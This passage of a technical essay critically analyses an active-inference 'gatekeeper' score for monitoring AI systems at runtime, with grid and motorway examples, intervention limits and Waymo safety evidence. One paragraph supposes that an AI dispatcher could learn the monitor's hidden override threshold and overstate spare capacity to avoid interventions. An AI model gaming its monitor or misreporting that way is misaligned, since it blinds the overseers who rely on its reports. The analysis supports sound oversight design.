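Once stakeholders have agreed on a loss for each outcome, the operator needs a way to score the AI system's plans while the system is running. Suppose the system dispatches power in one district, and the losses are 0 for normal service, 2 for planned half-hour power cuts and 10 for an unplanned blackout. The obvious score for a plan is its expected loss.

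Walters and colleagues propose a score called Cumulative Risk Exposure, which measures how far a plan's likely outcomes are from the ones stakeholders prefer. Computing it requires writing those preferences as probabilities.

### From losses to a preference distribution

Statisticians measure how far one probability distribution is from another with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *q* gives the predicted probability of each outcome and *P* the probability to compare it with, the divergence is

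*D*(*q*, *P*) = Σ *q* × ln(*q* / *P*),

summed over the outcomes. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes very large if *q* gives a substantial probability to something that is almost impossible under *P*.

In active inference, *P* is a preference distribution, which gives preferred outcomes higher probabilities whether or not they are likely to happen. Walters and colleagues suggest the Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics:

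*P* = exp(−*βL*) / *Z*.

*L* is the loss of an outcome, and *Z* is the sum of exp(−*βL*) over all outcomes. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The number *β* sets how steeply desirability falls as the loss rises. In Boltzmann rationality, *β* measures how reliably people pick the better option, but here it measures the strength of a preference.

To find *β*, Walters and colleagues ask stakeholders how desirable the best and worst outcomes are. If normal service is 1,000 times as desirable as a blackout, exp(10*β*) = 1,000, so *β* = ln(1,000) / 10, or about 0.69. Each extra unit of loss then halves an outcome's desirability. For the district this gives:

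| Outcome | Loss | exp(−*βL*) | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 0 | 1 | 79.9% |
| Planned cuts | 2 | 0.251 | 20.1% |
| Blackout | 10 | 0.001 | 0.08% |

It is hard to say what "1,000 times as desirable" means to the person answering. It can't be a ratio of utilities, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. It can't be inferred from her answers to standard gambles either, because they determine the losses 0, 2 and 10 but are compatible with any *β*. If we read the probabilities literally, she would like planned cuts on a fifth of all days, though she would surely rather have none. The percentages also depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If the analyst lists cuts in the north and south of the district separately, each with a loss of 2, the total preference probability of cuts rises to 33%.

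### Free energy and the value of information

The rest of the score comes from variational free energy, which measures how well a set of beliefs explains an observation. Suppose a control room receives a low voltage reading, *o*, and the hidden cause, *x*, could be a damaged line or a broken sensor. Let *q*(*x*) be the engineers' beliefs about the cause and *p*(*x*, *o*) their model's probability for each combination of cause and reading. The variational free energy is the average of ln *q*(*x*) − ln *p*(*x*, *o*) under their beliefs, which equals

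*D*(*q*(*x*), *p*(*x* given *o*)) − ln *p*(*o*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the engineers believe, so they can reduce the free energy only by moving their beliefs towards the correct probabilities given the reading.

Scoring a plan takes two changes. The analyst averages over everything the operator might observe under the plan, and replaces the ordinary model with a biased one, *P*(*o*, *x*), in which preferred outcomes are more likely. The result is the expected free energy, the average of

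ln *q*(*x*) − ln *P*(*o*, *x*).

If we write the biased model as *P*(*o*) × *q*(*x* given *o*), which combines preferences over outcomes with ordinary beliefs about their causes, this becomes

expected free energy = −average of ln *P*(*o*) − *I*.

The first part is low when the plan leads to preferred outcomes. The second, *I*, is the expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence between beliefs after and before the observation. *I* is never negative and is subtracted from the score. Lower scores are better, so more informative plans score better.

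Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, questioned where this credit comes from. They argued that the natural way to extend variational free energy to future events uses the beliefs people will hold after the observation, so that ln *q*(*x* given *o*) replaces ln *q*(*x*). They call the result the free energy of the future, which equals the expected free energy plus *I*. Minimising it discourages exploration, so curiosity doesn't follow automatically from minimising free energy.

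Walters and colleagues remark that the information terms in the two quantities differ only in their sign. The formulas they print do look that way, but the two formulas split the biased model differently. With the same split in both, one of the quantities has no information term at all:

| Biased model | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(*o*) × *q*(*x* given *o*) | Preference term − *I* | Preference term |
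| *P*(*o* given *x*) × *q*(*x*) | Preference term | Preference term + *I* |

Walters and colleagues take the expected free energy from the top row and the free energy of the future from the bottom row. The preference terms are the same in both rows only if stakeholders value an outcome equally whatever caused it. That is at least a natural assumption about people who were asked only about outcomes.

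They recommend the version that adds *I* for safety-critical uses, where the aim is to avoid unexpected behaviour, because it gives predictable futures lower scores. They would keep the version that subtracts *I* for fields such as research and corporate strategy, where there is a lot to discover, or the arts, where failure does little harm.

But learning something isn't dangerous in itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a line is damaged, and that running normally on a damaged line would cause a blackout. Without an inspection, the operator's best choice is planned cuts, with a loss of 2. An inspection would show whether the line is damaged, and the operator would need the cuts only if it is, so the expected loss would fall to 1. The inspection would also bring an information gain *I* of ln 2, or about 0.69. With *β* at 0.69, the safety-critical version penalises that gain as much as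 one extra unit of loss, which cancels the inspection's benefit.

### Assembling Cumulative Risk Exposure

Walters and colleagues combine these parts into a risk for each moment *t*,

*G*ₜ = *E* ± *H* / *β*,

where *E* is the preference term and *H* the information term, which they also call the entropic term. The operator chooses the sign. Cumulative Risk Exposure is the discounted sum of these risks up to a planning horizon,

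*G*₀ + *γG*₁ + *γ*²*G*₂ + …

with *γ* between 0 and 1. If the information term is left out and *E* is simply the expected loss, a plan with expected losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 over the next three hours scores 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.36 when *γ* is 0.9.

Neither the discount nor the horizon comes from the stakeholders' answers. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, a blackout 24 hours away counts 8% as much as one now. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, point out that discounting is used to keep infinite sums finite, and they drop it for plans of limited length. A gatekeeper that looks only a day ahead could do the same. If it does discount, someone should be able to explain why a blackout matters less when it happens a few hours later.

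Anyone who implements the score from the paper should also check its algebra, because four of the printed formulas don't match the derivation:

| Formula | Printed version | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz free energy, the physical model for the score | Energy + entropy / *β* | Energy − entropy / *β* |
| Preference term in the free energy of the future, final line | +average of ln *P* | −average of ln *P* |
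| Weight of the information term when *E* is −ln *P* | 1/*β* in one line, 1 in the next | 1 |
| Score without the information term | Expected loss | *β* × expected loss + ln *Z* |

The wrong sign on the preference term would be the most harmful in practice, because a gatekeeper that minimised the printed formula would look for the outcomes stakeholders like least. It is clearly a slip, since the line above has the minus sign. The uncertain weight on the information term is easier to miss. It should be 1/*β* if *E* is the loss itself, or 1 if *E* is −ln *P*, which already contains *β*. Using 1/*β* with −ln *P* makes the inspection's information worth 1.45 units of loss instead of 1.

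Leaving out *β* and ln *Z* doesn't affect how the gatekeeper ranks plans of the same length, because every plan's score changes in the same way. But it can change whether a plan passes a fixed limit. For a single step with an expected loss of 2, the full formula gives 0.69 × 2 + 0.22, or about 1.61. If the limit is 1.8, the plan passes under the full formula but fails when its score is just the expected loss of 2.

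Without the information term, Cumulative Risk Exposure ranks plans exactly as discounted expected loss does. The free-energy derivation therefore does not affect the decision, and nobody needs to ask the hospital director whether normal service is 1,000 times as desirable as a blackout.

If the operator will see exactly what happens, the information it gains is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, −Σ *q* ln *q*, which measures how spread out they are and is zero only when the outcome is certain. Expected free energy then equals the KL divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, as Da Costa and colleagues show. Walters and colleagues drop the information term in their driving experiment on the grounds that the gatekeepers could observe the simulated road completely, but complete observation doesn't remove the term. Leaving it out was therefore a choice, and it seems to have been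 a good one.

### A sure loss against a gamble

On a cold evening the district's operator can order planned cuts, which carry a certain loss of 2, or run with thin reserves, which carries a 20% chance of a blackout and an 80% chance of normal service. The expected loss is 2 either way, because planned cuts have a loss of 2 on this scale only if stakeholders said they were exactly as bad as a 20% chance of a blackout.

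The entropy of the certain option is zero and that of the gamble is 0.50. The scores for a single step are:

| Score | Planned cuts | Thin reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 2 |
| KL divergence (entropy subtracted) | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| Entropy added | 1.61 | 2.11 |

Under the KL divergence, the operator should risk a blackout rather than order cuts if the chance of one is below about 29%. Adding the entropy instead lowers that threshold to about 14%. Stakeholders are indifferent at 20%, so either version of the information term moves the threshold away from their stated preference.

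A higher *β* shrinks the distortion but doesn't remove it. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as *β* grows without limit, minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and that ties in expected reward go to the option with the higher entropy, which they describe as keeping options open. For a grid operator, this means the gamble wins the tie at every value of *β*.

The KL divergence can even conflict with dominance. A system that provides normal service every day has a divergence of ln *Z*, or about 0.22, from the preference distribution. A system that matched the distribution, with planned cuts on a fifth of days and an occasional blackout, would score zero. Adding the entropy causes the opposite problem. Suppose one plan makes a blackout certain, while a second has a 1% chance of a slightly milder blackout, with a loss of 9, and otherwise ends in the same blackout. The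 second plan is never worse and sometimes better, but it gets a higher risk score (7.18 against 7.13) because its outcome is less predictable.

These results are hard to reconcile with the common claim that expected free energy is risk-averse. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim and recommends the approach for uses such as robot-assisted surgery. In its example, a T-shaped maze, one of the two top arms gives $1,000 for each step spent there, the other takes $1,000, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. An agent with two moves ends with $1,000 for certain if it visits the cue first. If it tries an arm first, it learns the same thing but ends with either $2,000 or $0. The paper reports that an agent minimising expected free energy goes to the cue, while one that maximises expected reward plus information gain has no reason to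 prefer the cue to an arm.

The formula doesn't seem to support this. The paper makes the logarithm of each preference proportional to the money, so the prize and the penalty cancel and an arm has the same average log preference as the cue. The entropy is also the same, because the agent is equally unsure which arm holds the prize in both cases. The two first moves therefore have the same expected free energy, so the score doesn't favour caution.

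A KL divergence does become enormous when a plan risks something the preference distribution treats as nearly impossible, which is the best argument for the claim, but that caution comes from the shape of the preference distribution. If an analyst drew it as a bell curve centred on zero loss, −ln *P* would grow with the square of the loss. Planned cuts would count as 4 and the gamble as 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the operator would order the cuts unless the curve was very wide. With a Boltzmann distribution, −ln *P* grows in proportion to the loss, so the two plans tie on that term and entropy breaks the tie in favour of the gamble. An operator that wants more caution than expected loss provides would do better to ask stakeholders for it openly.

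### When credit for information helps

Information can be valuable even to someone who cares only about outcomes, as the inspection of the line showed. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks whether expected free energy values information correctly. Wei compares it with a Bayes-optimal planner, which maximises expected reward and takes into account that it will learn from future observations. This planner inspects the line because the result may let it avoid ordering cuts. A naive planner chooses as if it would never observe anything again, so it assigns no value to inspecting. The standard form of expected free energy makes the same assumption but adds a reward for information, which partly compensates for the error.

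Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward each planner loses compared with the Bayes-optimal planner, and the limit is lower for the planner with the credit. But with rewards of up to 6.9 in magnitude, as in the district, and a discount factor of 0.9, the credit reduces the part of the limit that depends on information by only about 1.6%. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a better result in any particular case.

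The proof assumes that preferences are strong enough for the reward from acting on an observation to outweigh the credit for collecting more. It also assumes that every step gains at least 2 nats of information, more than is needed to identify one of seven equally likely causes. The inspection provides only 0.69 nats. Wei considers this a pessimistic case because the planners differ little when uncertainty disappears quickly.

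The credit is only a rough substitute for the value of information, because information gain depends only on how uncertain the answer was, not on what the operator can do with it. For the suspect line, the two happen to match, since the inspection saves one unit of loss and earns one unit of credit. But if planned cuts had a loss of 0.2 instead of 2, the inspection would save only 0.1 and still earn one unit of credit.

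A planner that already anticipates its own learning doesn't need the credit. Wei notes that a newer "sophisticated" form of expected free energy also does this but keeps the credit, so its agents may collect information even when doing so hurts their performance on the task. To prevent this, someone has to set *β* high enough for the rewards to outweigh the information available. The right *β* then depends on the environment as well as on what stakeholders want, so asking them how desirable a blackout is can't reveal it.

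If a gatekeeper can simulate what the operator would learn and do next, it can directly calculate the expected loss of plans that include an inspection. Otherwise, a small credit for information may be a reasonable shortcut. The version that Walters and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses penalizes information, which would presumably make a naive planner worse, since it already undervalues information.

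### Four ways to write the same goal

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, an analyst can write the preference distribution in several ways. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compared four of them in a simulated grid of nine squares. Agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right without knowing beforehand where each move would take them. A "hard" goal put almost all the preference probability on the final square, while a "soft" goal also spread it over nearby squares. Some agents kept the same distribution throughout. Others used a technique called goal shaping, in which a new distribution for each step traced a route to the goal.

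Ten agents of each type made 200 attempts each. All the agents with hard goals and a route succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals and a route still failed occasionally. Agents without a route learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt before recovering to at least 60% in most attempts. Among these agents, soft goals worked slightly better than hard ones. But the agents without a route learned more about the grid and found all six ways to the goal, so they might cope better if something blocked a path.

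Of the 256 possible four-move plans, 250 fail. Without a route, some failing plans came to score better than plans that succeed. The agents had rarely tried these failing plans, so they spread their predictions of where the plans led over many squares. A spread-out prediction has a lower KL divergence from a concentrated preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

Suppose the goal has a preference probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares has 0.01. A plan that is certain to reach the goal on its fourth move spends three steps in other squares. Each of those steps adds ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, to the plan's divergence, and the fourth adds 0.08. If the agent instead knows nothing about where a plan leads, so that all nine squares are equally likely after every move, each step adds 1.9.

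| Total over four steps | Plan known to succeed | Unknown plan |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Expected −ln *P*, without entropy | 13.9 | 16.4 |

The unknown plan has the lower divergence only because its entropy is higher, which is also why the gamble on thin reserves scored better than the planned cuts. When the preferences specify a route, the preferred square changes at each step. The successful plan matches it every time, and its total divergence is about 0.3.

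Torresan and colleagues add that their agents mostly reached the goal anyway. Another part of the method penalized unfamiliar plans, and the agents chose each move by adding up the support for it across all plans instead of following the top-scoring plan. A gatekeeper that relied on the KL divergence alone would have neither protection. It could assign a lower risk score to an untried dispatch schedule than to a familiar one with a few minor planned cuts. The untried schedule might be fine, but its low score would reflect the gatekeeper's lack of information about it.

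A fixed preference distribution also can't represent preferences that change with circumstances. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that should not cross a solid lane line except to make way for an emergency vehicle. Other drivers honk if it crosses a solid line. The car's dislike of honking is constant, but its preference for the other lane is mild in normal traffic and much stronger in an emergency. The paper tests seven combinations of solid and dashed lines with and without an emergency. The car stayed behind a solid line when there was no siren and crossed it when there was one, despite the honking.

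The simulation shows that the method can represent such a conflict, but not that the preferences are right, because Constant and colleagues chose the numbers by hand to illustrate the idea and built the model for this one task. The car also has to infer which preferences apply. Its model starts with a 12.5% probability of an emergency, and gives an 87.5% chance of hearing a siren in an emergency and a 12.5% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, one siren raises the probability of an emergency to only 50%, and a second raises it to 87.5%.

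Stakeholders on the grid may likewise find it unacceptable to cut off a neighbourhood on an ordinary day, but regrettable and right to do so when it prevents a regional collapse. They would then have to supply a set of losses for each situation, and the gatekeeper would need a model that can distinguish the situations. The operator could instead list the two kinds of cutoff as separate outcomes, each with its own loss. That keeps the ordinary expected-loss calculation, but the list gets longer and the gatekeeper still has to estimate how likely a collapse is.

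## Setting a limit and intervening while the system runs

Once a gatekeeper can score an AI system's plans, someone has to decide which scores are too high and how the gatekeeper should respond. Walters and colleagues tried one arrangement on a simulated motorway, where gatekeepers could switch cars between two ways of driving.

### The motorway experiment

Each simulation had 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively, and the other twelve were test cars. A test car could drive aggressively, following closely and forcing its way into gaps, or defensively. Both styles were fixed programs that worked out acceleration and lane changes by rule, without any machine learning. The experiment compared four setups:

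- All 12 test cars drove aggressively throughout.
- All 12 drove defensively throughout.
- Four had gatekeepers and the other eight drove aggressively.
- All 12 had gatekeepers.

Each setup ran 1,200 times. A run lasted 80 time steps unless one of four tracked cars crashed or six or more cars were in a collision, in which case it ended early.

The loss combined three rewards with the sign reversed. A car earned the most for speed at a target speed, and less the further it was from that speed. A crash brought a fixed penalty. The reward for defensive driving started at a maximum and fell, for each nearby car, by an amount proportional to

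(*w*² + *ζ*) / (2^*m* × *d*).

Here *w* is the speed at which the two cars are closing in, *d* is the distance between them and *m* is the number of lanes separating them. The constant *ζ* adds a penalty for closeness even when the gap isn't shrinking. If we ignore *ζ*, the penalty is four times as large at a closing speed of 10 metres per second as at 5, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The penalty halves if the other car is one lane over.

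Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and added up the discounted expected loss. It then replaced this score with the average for its neighbourhood. The limit was 2, but switching at exactly that value would have made cars change back and forth whenever the score hovered around it. The gatekeeper therefore made its car defensive when the average rose above 2.2 (1.1 times the limit) and aggressive again when it fell below 1.8 (0.9 times the limit). Changing style took ten steps, as long as the forecast, so a car would only just finish becoming defensive by the time the most distant danger in the forecast arrived.

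### Results

| Setup | Crashes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All aggressive | Substantially more than all defensive | Higher on average than all defensive |
| All defensive | Some, but expected to be the fewest | Lower on average than all aggressive |
| Four gatekeepers | Slightly fewer than all aggressive | Not described separately |
| Twelve gatekeepers | Close to all defensive for the first half, then more | Well below both fixed styles around step 25 |

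With twelve gatekeepers, the cars drove about as fast as aggressive ones in the first half of the run, while keeping almost as safe a distance as defensive ones. Typically 10% to 40% of the test cars were in defensive mode at any one time. Switching between the styles gave a better combination of speed and distance than either style alone. But crashes rose later in the run, so a stakeholder who cares mainly about crashes would still have preferred defensive driving throughout.

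Walters and colleagues plot the results as curves and don't give their values. In their chart, the loss axis has marks from 0.125 to 0.2 per step, and the crash axis has marks up to 750 of the 1,200 runs. Crashes were therefore probably common in the worst setup, as the researchers intended, because they wanted enough crashes to count. Without discounting, the limit of 2 over ten steps means an average loss of 0.2 per step, which is near the top of the range of average losses.

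The abstract reports that gatekeepers "even at low penetration, can generate significant positive externalities" for safety. The setup with four gatekeepers covered a third of the test cars and a sixth of all traffic, and the text calls its effect on collisions slight but measurable. The text describes tracking four gatekeeper-controlled cars for collisions, so the gain may have gone to those cars alone. Showing an externality, which would be a benefit to cars without gatekeepers, would require counting those cars' crashes separately.

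### What the experiment did not test

The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant nearby and simulate it with the right model of how cars behave. A real gatekeeper would have to estimate what other drivers intend and might miss a car hidden behind a lorry. Walters and colleagues point out that the improvement came from a single number, the loss, without the usual set of vehicle sensors. But calculating the loss required every nearby car's position and speed, which on a real road would have to come from sensors.

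The researchers also assumed that the loss was correct. They chose the target speed and the crash penalty by judgement, although the paper calls the preferences stakeholder-defined. Errors can also arise when someone converts a correct list of preferences into a score, as they did for the failing plans in Torresan and colleagues' grid.

The experiment didn't include a rival safety method. An obvious one is a rule that makes a car defensive whenever it would hit the car ahead within three seconds at its present speed. Another is a fixed style halfway between the two driving styles. The loss rewards both speed and distance, so a moderate driver might have beaten both extremes without any forecasting. A third is to switch cars at random while keeping the same share of them defensive, which would test whether the forecasts add anything.

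Finally, Walters and colleagues propose hiding the stakeholders' preferences from the AI system so that it can't learn to exploit flaws in the score. The experiment couldn't test this because the driving styles were fixed and no system was learning. A learning system could infer much about the preferences from the interventions alone. If a gatekeeper overrode every dispatch schedule with less than 5% spare capacity, an AI dispatcher trained to avoid overrides would learn to plan for 5.1%. That is harmless if the capacity exists, but the dispatcher might also learn to overstate it.

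### Choosing the limit

Walters and colleagues picked the limit of 2 by hand and expect the choice to be easier when losses have meaningful units. Stakeholders' losses can determine the limit if someone can forecast what happens after an intervention. The gatekeeper should intervene when continuing has a higher expected loss than the fallback, meaning the arrangement that would take over. If the fallback in the power district is planned cuts, the limit is their loss of 2, equal to the expected loss from a 20% chance of a blackout. If human dispatchers could take over instead, with a 5% chance of a blackout and otherwise normal service, the limit would be 0.5.

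A fixed limit is a shortcut for comparing the AI system with the human dispatchers, and it fails when conditions make both perform worse. During a storm, the AI system's schedule might score 3 and the dispatchers' 4, where higher is worse. A gatekeeper with a fixed limit of 2 would hand control to the dispatchers, who would do worse. Simulating both options avoids this mistake but roughly doubles the computation.

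The limit also has to change when the losses change. Walters and colleagues suggest that stakeholders who want fewer collisions need only change their preferences or raise the crash penalty. That may not be enough if the software rescales losses to a fixed range. Suppose the best possible reward is 2, a crash has a reward of −8, and the software converts these to losses of 0 and 1. Tailgating, with a reward of 1, then has a loss of 0.1 per step, or 1 over ten steps. If the crash penalty rises to 18, a crash still has a loss of 1, but tailgating falls to 0.05 per step. With the limit still at 2, the gatekeeper would become less likely to intervene, even though the stakeholders wanted fewer collisions.

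### Keeping interventions stable

Switching itself causes some loss, because a handover from an AI dispatcher to human staff takes time and the staff may need a while to understand the situation. If each handover in either direction has a loss of 0.2 and the fallback has a loss of 2, a simple rule is to intervene when the AI's loss rises above 2.2 and hand back when it falls below 1.8. The motorway experiment used the same switching points, but here they follow from a handover loss that stakeholders and operators can discuss.

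The gap between the switching points must also be wide enough to allow for noise in the forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a blackout is exactly 20%. The loss in each simulated future is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 4, so the average over 128 futures has a standard error of 4/√128, or about 0.35. The average would then exceed 2.2 by luck alone in about one check in four. With 1,600 futures, the standard error falls to 0.1, and this would happen in only about one check in 40.

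Rare disasters are harder to check for. If a schedule has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a regional blackout, 88% of checks with 128 futures will contain no blackout. The other 12% will give an estimate of 0.8% or more, at least about eight times the true chance. Whether the gatekeeper intervenes would therefore depend mostly on luck. The usual remedy is to simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and give those futures less weight, but this requires knowing which conditions are dangerous.

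Two switching points don't prevent every kind of repeated switching. A car might score 2.5 when driving aggressively and 1.5 when driving defensively in the same traffic. If the gatekeeper always scores the current style, it makes the car defensive, the score drops below 1.8, the gatekeeper hands control back, and the score returns to 2.5. To decide when to hand control back, the gatekeeper should simulate the aggressive style, even while the car is driving defensively.

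An intervention that comes in time may still take a while to bring the risk down. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, measures both how far the risk exceeds its limit and for how long. It squares the excess at each step and adds up the squares until the system is safe again. Let *V* be the squared excess when the monitor detects the problem. If the intervention removes an average share *α* of the squared excess per step, while new disturbances add at most *ε*, and the system counts as safe once the squared excess is no more than *η*, the expected total is at most

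*η* × *V* / (*αη* − *ε*).

With *V* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *η* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, the total is at most 2.5. If the intervention removes only 10% per step, *αη* equals *ε* and the formula gives no upper limit. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how well interventions work, and stakeholders can't supply that information. Their losses also don't justify squaring the excess. Squaring treats an excess of 1 for one step as equal to an excess of 0.1 for 100 steps, although the second adds up to ten times as much expected loss.

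### Who bears the risk

Averaging scores across a neighbourhood can hide one car's high score, a drawback that doesn't appear in the motorway results. If one car scores 5 and its four neighbours each score 1, the average is 1.8 and none of them becomes defensive. A gatekeeper could avoid this by also checking each car's own score.

The same problem arises when people judge a technology by its total harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that an automated vehicle isn't acceptable just because it causes fewer deaths overall than human drivers. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because automated vehicles roll through stop signs. Koopman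 and Widen expect the public to reject both outcomes, and they are probably right.

The second example also involves negligence, which the law judges case by case. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. Koopman and Widen argue that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle someone to commit one homicide. They would hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. They also would not let a company ignore crashes that were legally someone else's fault. For example, a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being to blame.

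Koopman and Widen's other objections concern measurement. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. New automated vehicles also have safety equipment that many older cars lack. If automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer and the computer driver makes it somewhat less safe, the car may still be safer than the average human-driven car. They call this a risk subsidy and cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off.

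Deaths are also too rare to measure safety early on. Americans drive about 74 million miles per road death, while robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles when Koopman and Widen wrote. At the human rate, three million miles would produce 0.04 deaths on average, so a record of zero deaths is almost no evidence that the cars are safer. A company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than average. Even that figure assumes that crashes are independent, but a faulty software update could cause many at once.

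An advocate of preference-based rules can answer part of this by pointing out that Cumulative Risk Exposure doesn't have to count every death equally. Stakeholders can list "a child killed at a school bus" or "a pedestrian killed by a car that ran a stop sign" as separate outcomes and give them larger losses. Koopman and Widen's examples then show that a count of deaths is a poor loss function, but they don't rule out using a single score.

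However, this reply doesn't address concern about how harm is distributed. Suppose two policies each lead to ten deaths, with the same loss assigned to each death. The first policy's victims are spread across a city, while the second's all live on one street. Adding up the losses treats the policies as equal. To represent an objection to the second, stakeholders would have to value whole patterns of harm, and there are far too many to list. It is more practical to keep the score and add a separate limit for each group at particular risk, such as pedestrians or road workers. The gatekeeper can calculate these group risks from the futures it already simulates. A flat ban on running red lights would also deal with negligence better than a very large loss, which could be outweighed by enough time saved. Each extra limit brings more false alarms, so the list should be short.

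Evidence from the road has also improved since 2024. The insurance institute compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, counting crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes the comparison as some of the strongest evidence so far. The trade association NetChoice cites Waymo's own analysis from June 2026, which covers five areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. Injury crashes fell by 82% overall and by 93% for those involving pedestrians, so at least for Waymo, the technology doesn't seem to have shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians. Crashes causing serious or fatal injuries fell by 94%, but that figure combines the two, so it doesn't settle the question about deaths.

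This evidence covers only Waymo. According to IIHS, American companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. Even for Waymo, the institute's researchers had to make time-consuming adjustments for differences between company reports and reports from human drivers. Koopman and Widen's warning about baselines still applies to most of the industry.

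### A model driver as a benchmark

Another way to judge a car is to compare its behaviour with a good human driver's in a dangerous situation. This is closer to the legal test for negligence, and it doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a model of such a driver from the same mathematics as Cumulative Risk Exposure. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD is a benchmark for evaluating cars, so it provides no evidence that gatekeepers based on active inference work on real roads.

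The model driver predicts where another vehicle might go over the next six seconds, assuming at first that the vehicle will obey the rules of the road. Its preferences are to keep its speed, stay in its lane, brake and steer gently, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. At each step it calculates how far its current plan falls short of these preferences and adds the shortfall to a running total. When the total reaches a limit, it makes a new plan. In one simulation, the car ahead braked sharply and the model took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to detect the braking, another 0.6 to reach the limit, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake.

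Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, a car turning right into the driver's path at an intersection. The model reproduced the main differences in how people reacted to two versions of this conflict, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about drivers, although each test involved only one other vehicle, which didn't respond to the driver.

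Removing the running total made the model react at once. It avoided every collision with a car that turned at the intersection without stopping, a situation in which people often crashed. But when an oncoming car drifted only partly into its lane, it usually braked to a halt early and could no longer steer out of the way. A gatekeeper that can only stop a system, or switch it to a cautious mode, could fail in the same way. Someone should check whether the fallback still works when the gatekeeper intervenes early.

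The researchers chose the model's preferences to make it behave like human drivers, not to represent stakeholders' values. A collision at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 10,000, leaving the road 15,000, and driving on a lane line 1,000. Small changes to the collision penalty made the fit much worse, but changes to the penalty for leaving the road made no significant difference, so the 15,000 is close to a guess. Walters and colleagues report no similar check of how their own results depend on their crash penalty. Dropping the driver model's credit for information also made no significant difference, except to reaction times behind a braking car, though it did matter in other simulations where the driver's view was limited.

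The model's usefulness as a benchmark depends on how good a driver it represents. Waymo describes it as careful and competent, which is also the legal standard in Britain. But the published version matches ordinary people in driving simulators, including their failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for it at a shallow angle, the model crashed in 82% of simulations, and most participants crashed too. When it evaluated ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A regulator could reasonably choose the second version as the benchmark, or a better driver, but that choice is a judgement about acceptable risk and can't be settled by fitting a model to human data.

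Waymo also has an interest in the answer. Four of the seven researchers worked for the company, which funded part of the university's work. The code is public for research use, so others can at least check the model. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test that used a simpler reference driver in simulations of reconstructed fatal collisions. In the 16 conflicts compared, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the reference driver 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system. Waymo's system did better in every conflict, but 16 are too few to rule out others in which the reference driver would protect people better, particularly in situations that nobody has reconstructed.

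## Carrying uncertainty about the world and about preferences into the decision

A gatekeeper that compares one risk estimate with one limit treats both numbers as correct, which they rarely will be on a power grid. Engineers may disagree about how often AI dispatch would cause a blackout, and a stakeholder may be unsure how bad one would be. If the operator settles each doubt with a best guess, nobody can see whether the decision depended on the guesses.

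### Scoring every pair

The general calculation starts with a list of plausible world models, each weighted by the probability that it is right, and a list of plausible utility functions, also weighted. An analyst calculates each option's expected utility under every pairing of a world model with a utility function, then applies a rule that turns these scores into a decision.

Suppose the operator has two world models for a year of AI dispatch. In the first, with a weight of 0.8, the chance of a blackout is 0.0005. In the second, with a weight of 0.2, it is 0.01, perhaps because the AI system mishandles voltage oscillations. The average chance is 0.0024. The stakeholders' answers also fit two utility functions, which the analyst considers equally likely. Under one, the cost of a blackout is 100 times the benefit of a working system, and under the other it is 1,000 times. If the benefit is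 1 and refusing the system is worth 0, allowing it is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance of a blackout and *C* its cost:

| Chance of a blackout | Blackout costs 100 | Blackout costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (weight 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 (weight 0.2) | −0.01 | −9.01 |

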